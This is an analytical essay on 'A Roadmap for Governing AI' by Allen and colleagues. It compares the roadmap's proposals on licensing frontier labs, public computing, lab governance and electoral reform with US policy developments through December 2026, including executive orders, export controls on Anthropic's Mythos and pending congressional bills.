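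An assembly that a company convenes can usually only advise, while board members can vote. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and national governments. Independence would stop a company from choosing the assembly's members or the question put to them, but it would also mean that nobody had to obey their answer. A regulator could help by requiring a lab to reply publicly to the assembly as a condition of its license. The preprint does not connect its licenses to its assemblies in this way.

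### The journal version

In the journal article's abstract, Allen and colleagues keep the six tasks but count 17 recommendations, one more than the preprint lists. They do not say there which one they added.

The journal article clearly puts more emphasis on power-sharing liberalism. The preprint's abstract said only that its framework was based in this theory. The journal abstract defines the theory as one that "restores protections of positive liberties to liberalism", argues that it fits AI better than the frameworks already in use, and applies it to each of the six tasks. The international comparison also seems to cover more places. The preprint covered China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but when Allen described the published research to Harvard Kennedy School, she also mentioned Israel, Brazil and Africa.

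### Would licensing spread power or concentrate it?

In the preprint, Allen and colleagues are concerned about the power of technology companies but hesitant about the tools that might limit it. They propose licenses when discussing new capabilities, but in their key recommendations they mention only "oversight" of frontier labs. They give one sentence to anti-monopoly tools, which they want governments to use to keep markets competitive.

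The recommendations are also inconsistent about the regulator. Under the first task it is "free-standing", but under the second it is the Department of Commerce in the American case. This matters because the president can fire the commerce secretary, whose department exists partly to promote business. The government's AI testing center is still part of that department, as Kornbluh (2026) points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*. A president would find it harder to redirect an independent commission, but voters would also have less influence over it.

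Critics of licensing fear that it would protect the largest firms, since new competitors may lack the money for testing and legal advice. Some large firms have asked for licensing themselves. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that Altman called on Congress to create an agency to license AI projects above a certain scale of capabilities, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon said much the same. More recently, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* said that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI innovation. This support does not prove that licensing would serve incumbents, since a company can support a rule because it is right, but it is a good reason to check who writes the licensing conditions.

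At present, AI companies would probably help write the roadmap's gating criteria. In its comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Under that proposal, a government center would develop the methods later, with the firms it would be evaluating. The roadmap has the same problem, because a regulator that licenses labs before it knows how to test their models will depend on the labs to tell it what is safe.

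*Society-oriented AI governance* warns more generally against central authority, which it describes as slow, prone to bottlenecks and vulnerable to capture by industry. It proposes a federated system in which government keeps its regulatory powers but is otherwise equal to other stakeholders. The concerns are reasonable, but the proposal conflicts with Allen's theory because it would give a company equal standing with the government that represents everyone the company's products affect.

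Licensing can also concentrate power in officials. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, from June 2026, argues that a US executive order on supposedly voluntary testing had in practice created mandatory licensing. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest model, and OpenAI was limiting access to its own at the government's request. Officials who can block a model without published criteria have the kind of unaccountable power that the roadmap was meant to prevent. Clear gating criteria, a right of appeal and public reasons for each decision would reduce this danger, but the preprint proposes only the criteria.

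Those who favor licensing reply that the alternative is private control. The Brookings article on federal law describes relying only on self-regulation as somewhere between "naïveté and hubris". It proposes that industry and civil society set standards, certified independent auditors check compliance, and courts impose serious penalties. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a few executives and officials are making the main decisions without political accountability, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation and 63% favored a pause in AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place. The poll shows that many people want the government to act, but not that a licensing agency would do what they want.

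Restricting the open release of models would probably entrench the leading labs more than a license would, because a freely available model lets a university or a small company work without a large lab's permission. But once people have downloaded a dangerous model, no regulator can recall it. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* objects both that closed systems give a few private actors too much authority and that unrestricted release leaves nobody clearly responsible. It favors partial openness, which could include public reporting, access for regulators and controlled access for researchers. This would let outsiders learn much more about a model, but the company would still decide what to build and whom to sell it to.

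How much licensing favored large firms would depend on who needed a license. A rule limited to the most expensive projects would add little to their cost and not affect start-ups. The preprint would instead require a license for research likely to produce new capabilities, which could also apply to a university with a clever idea and a small budget.

A bigger weakness is that the preprint's license conditions all concern testing, deployment or security. A lab could meet them all and remain just as powerful, because none would limit its size, make it serve competitors on fair terms or give the public a vote in its decisions.

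Allen has since gone further, telling Harvard Kennedy School that technology development should decentralize both power and capital, and telling Gultasli that the country needs another era of trust-busting like that of the early twentieth century. Breaking up the largest companies would address concentrated power much more directly than licensing them. But it would also leave the AI Regulatory Body with more labs to inspect, each under pressure to release its next model before its rivals.

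## Reception and the fate of the proposals, 2024 to December 2026

Allen presented "A Roadmap for Governing AI" at a workshop of the research network she shares with her co-authors. The commentator was Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who works on the ethics of science and technology.

The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote an assessment soon after the preprint appeared. Most of it is summary, with some teasing. In one heading the firm asks whether the proposals are "just all arm waving", and it finds the hope that science graduates will spend time in national service "a little wistful". It concludes that the paper's principles can be as "vague and elusive" as those of the regulatory models it criticizes. But the firm values the paper's wider view of AI governance as a chance to invest in public goods, public servants and democracy as well as to manage narrow risks.

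The complaint about vagueness is fair when applied to the principles. A lawyer can tell a company whether it has published the test results a regulator requires, but not whether its product supports "connective and coordinating capacity". The complaint is less fair to the recommendations on licensing, public computing, company boards and elections, which are concrete enough to compare with later events. That comparison doesn't measure the paper's influence, because many other people were making similar proposals and none of the accounts of these events cited here credits the roadmap.

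### Frontier labs under Trump

Allen and colleagues wanted a public regulator to license frontier labs and set conditions for releasing their models. They hoped to build on President Biden's executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. He had campaigned against the order, saying it hindered innovation.

The administration changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a "voluntary framework" for government review of frontier models and expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, nevertheless described the order as the beginnings of a licensing system, because it provided for a government benchmark to determine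 when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. The center considered this a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. Such a benchmark would also help fill in the roadmap's gating criteria, which the preprint left blank.

Ten days later the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, its publicly available version. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice everyone lost access until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. An Amazon report about a way around the model's safeguards had apparently prompted it, and the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold to apply. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI got permission for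 a broad launch on 8 July.

The legal basis for these actions was weak. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorizing it, and the June order cited none. An essay for the Harvard Law Review concluded that export law fit the action against Anthropic poorly. The Commerce Department could in principle have listed the models themselves as controlled goods, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created that category.

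In August officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the voluntary framework. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. The roadmap recommended nearly the opposite, with published standards and no unregulated open releases. Semafor reported industry concern that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

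Whether this sort of licensing shares power depends on who gains the power the companies lose. Anthropic could not offer its best models for nearly three weeks, so the government can restrain a frontier lab. But the power went to the president and a few officials. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how a president could abuse it. He could secretly name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, and leave out the Democrats. Or he could delay one company's release while approving a rival's, perhaps a company his family had invested in. The article does not allege that either has happened.

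The Center for American Progress is a liberal advocacy group critical of the administration, but some of its concern is shared across party lines. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, told Semafor that the administration was building something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's system. The center also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified. A government that learns of a dangerous hacking tool may have to act before it can hold a hearing. That justifies an emergency power, but not a permanent one without published rules. The center wants any restriction to come with mandatory disclosure, court review, and perhaps a way for Congress to override it. Without such checks, licensing at the executive's discretion concentrates power and is, in Allen's terms, domination.

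The administration has also sought promises from the industry. In September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In early December, the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The roadmap also called for outside audits, but as part of a licensing system for labs. The accord is nonbinding, according to a description quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so an auditor who finds a serious problem may have little to rely on except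 publicity.

Congress has moved closer to the roadmap, though only in proposed legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. All three would put a new regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Conditions for release | Status |
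|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap (2024) | Labs, outside auditors and government departments | Licensed lab; model meets gating criteria | Policy paper |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Government approval | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Model meets government safety standards | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

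MONITOR is closest to the roadmap on licensing, and SAFE is closest on government testing. SAFE goes well beyond what Allen and colleagues proposed. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, by which time the labs would probably have released several more generations of models.

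The treatment of state laws has also changed. When House members introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, they wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could still protect its residents if a president captured or neglected the federal regulator. The roadmap hardly discusses this way of spreading power.

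Any of the three would improve on the present arrangement by giving the regulator a legal basis that elected representatives had approved, though a president could still pressure a regulator inside the Department of Commerce.

### Public computing

"A Roadmap for Governing AI" called for public computing that did not depend on the private sector. The public sector has since acquired much more computing power but still depends largely on private companies for it.

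The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, the month the preprint appeared. The pilot gives researchers computing time and other tools, many donated by technology companies. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which links the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI on them. The roadmap chose the same department, but the department is partnering with chipmakers and frontier labs, and the program's main purpose is scientific discovery.

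Two large states have their own projects. In 2024, New York began Empire AI, a computing center shared by the state's universities and funded by public money and private donors. In September 2025, California passed a law providing for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and report by January 2027.

These programs help academics who could never afford a frontier lab's equipment. They would help a regulator only if it could reserve time on the machines and get access to the companies' models. Officials who buy chips from Nvidia can still reach their own conclusions about a model, but this would be harder if the model's developer also supplied the tests and the engineers who ran them.

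### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

The roadmap suggested strict limits on investment in AI labs and a place for the public in running them.

OpenAI, by contrast, gave investors ordinary shares in place of capped profits in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before they let the change proceed, which gave public officials some influence, but the public got no seat on the board.

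Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its board is chosen in a more unusual way. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors, and stockholders elect the rest. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but that would not give the public any say in the company.

This partly addresses the roadmap's concern about investors, because they can own most of the stock and still not choose most of the directors. It does little about the gap in power between the public and technology executives. The trustees may choose well, but the people affected by the company's decisions cannot vote them out. Allen objects to this kind of reliance on benevolent guardians in her criticism of Rawls. A public company with ordinary voting shares would not satisfy her either, since it would give the most votes to those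 with the most money.

### Ballots, deliberation and data

Voters rejected most of the roadmap's electoral program in November 2024. Colorado, Idaho and Nevada turned down measures that combined open primaries with ranked-choice voting, and Oregon turned down ranked-choice voting alone. Arizona, Montana and South Dakota rejected changes to their party primaries, and Missouri banned ranked-choice voting in most elections. Alaska, which already had both reforms, kept them by fewer than a thousand votes. Washington, DC, adopted ranked-choice voting by a wide margin.

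These results are awkward for a theory that gives the public the final say. Allen can reply that parties with a stake in the old system campaigned against the changes, or that voters were unfamiliar with the new one. But supporters of reform had plenty of money in several of these states and still lost. Anyone who wants to improve elections before AI policy faces a long wait.

Public deliberation has done better. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, launched Engaged California in early 2025 and first used it to ask people in Los Angeles about recovery from that January's wildfires. A law intended to make the program last gives it some protection from a future governor with no interest in it. The program is a modest gain for the digital civic tools that the roadmap recommended governments fund, though consulting residents about fire recovery gives them far less power than control over a frontier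 lab would.

In *Setting the 2025-26 Agenda for the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation*, written in September 2025, Allen praised another state law as a model: Utah's Digital Choice Act, which a Republican governor had signed that year. The law gives people ownership of their data on digital platforms. It requires companies to let users take the data elsewhere and to make their services work with competitors', so that someone can leave a social network without losing touch with the people still on it. Allen cited it alongside a program begun by Maryland's Democratic governor, in which parents, schools and health providers plan together for local children. Allen compared such laws to small turns of an ocean liner, which eventually bring it to a very different place.

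The Utah law is a good example of spreading power without a new licensing agency. A similar rule for AI assistants could let people take years of conversations to a rival. Users could then choose between companies more easily, but they would have no more say in what those companies build, and the choice would be worth little if only a few firms can afford to train the best models.

### Allen's priorities by 2026

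In an interview with Gultasli, available by August 2026, Allen put the roadmap's sixth task first, giving working democracy priority over any particular AI rule. The position was not entirely new, but in 2024 she and her co-authors had described a regulator in some detail and discussed elections briefly. In 2026 she said that devising regulations was not really the problem.

Allen also made new proposals, including a "formally articulated bill of rights against the powers of AI". She thinks that existing constitutional rights already apply, but that legal scholars need to spell out how to protect them when a government can use AI for surveillance. For instance, a right against searches without a warrant protects people less if officials can infer the same facts from data they already hold. She cites the European Union's data protection law as a good start. Most of the rights she lists are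 negative liberties, which the roadmap criticized other frameworks for favoring. Her theory protects both negative and positive liberties, so the list is consistent with it, but the change of emphasis suggests that she now sees negative liberties as less secure.

Allen would also have the law treat a platform's algorithms differently from its users' speech. US law largely shields social media companies from liability for what people post. She argues that using an algorithm to select and promote posts is editorial work, and that companies that do this should face the same liability for defamation as newspapers. The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, which selects material and also writes the text.

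Allen's last suggestion is to test whether new models strengthen or weaken human judgment. The roadmap's bail software might fail this test even if its predictions were accurate. Allen calls the question hard and does not say how an evaluator would measure the effect.

The events of 2026 complicate her claim that democracy has to come first. She told Gultasli that power in the United States lay with people "in bed with the tech companies", yet the same government took Anthropic's best models off the market and delayed OpenAI's. It can evidently restrain technology companies, though it has not shown that it does so on the public's behalf. Her call for a new era of trust-busting faces a related difficulty, because breaking up the largest firms would take determined prosecutors and sympathetic courts over many years, and by her account those firms have captured the government that would have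 to begin the work.
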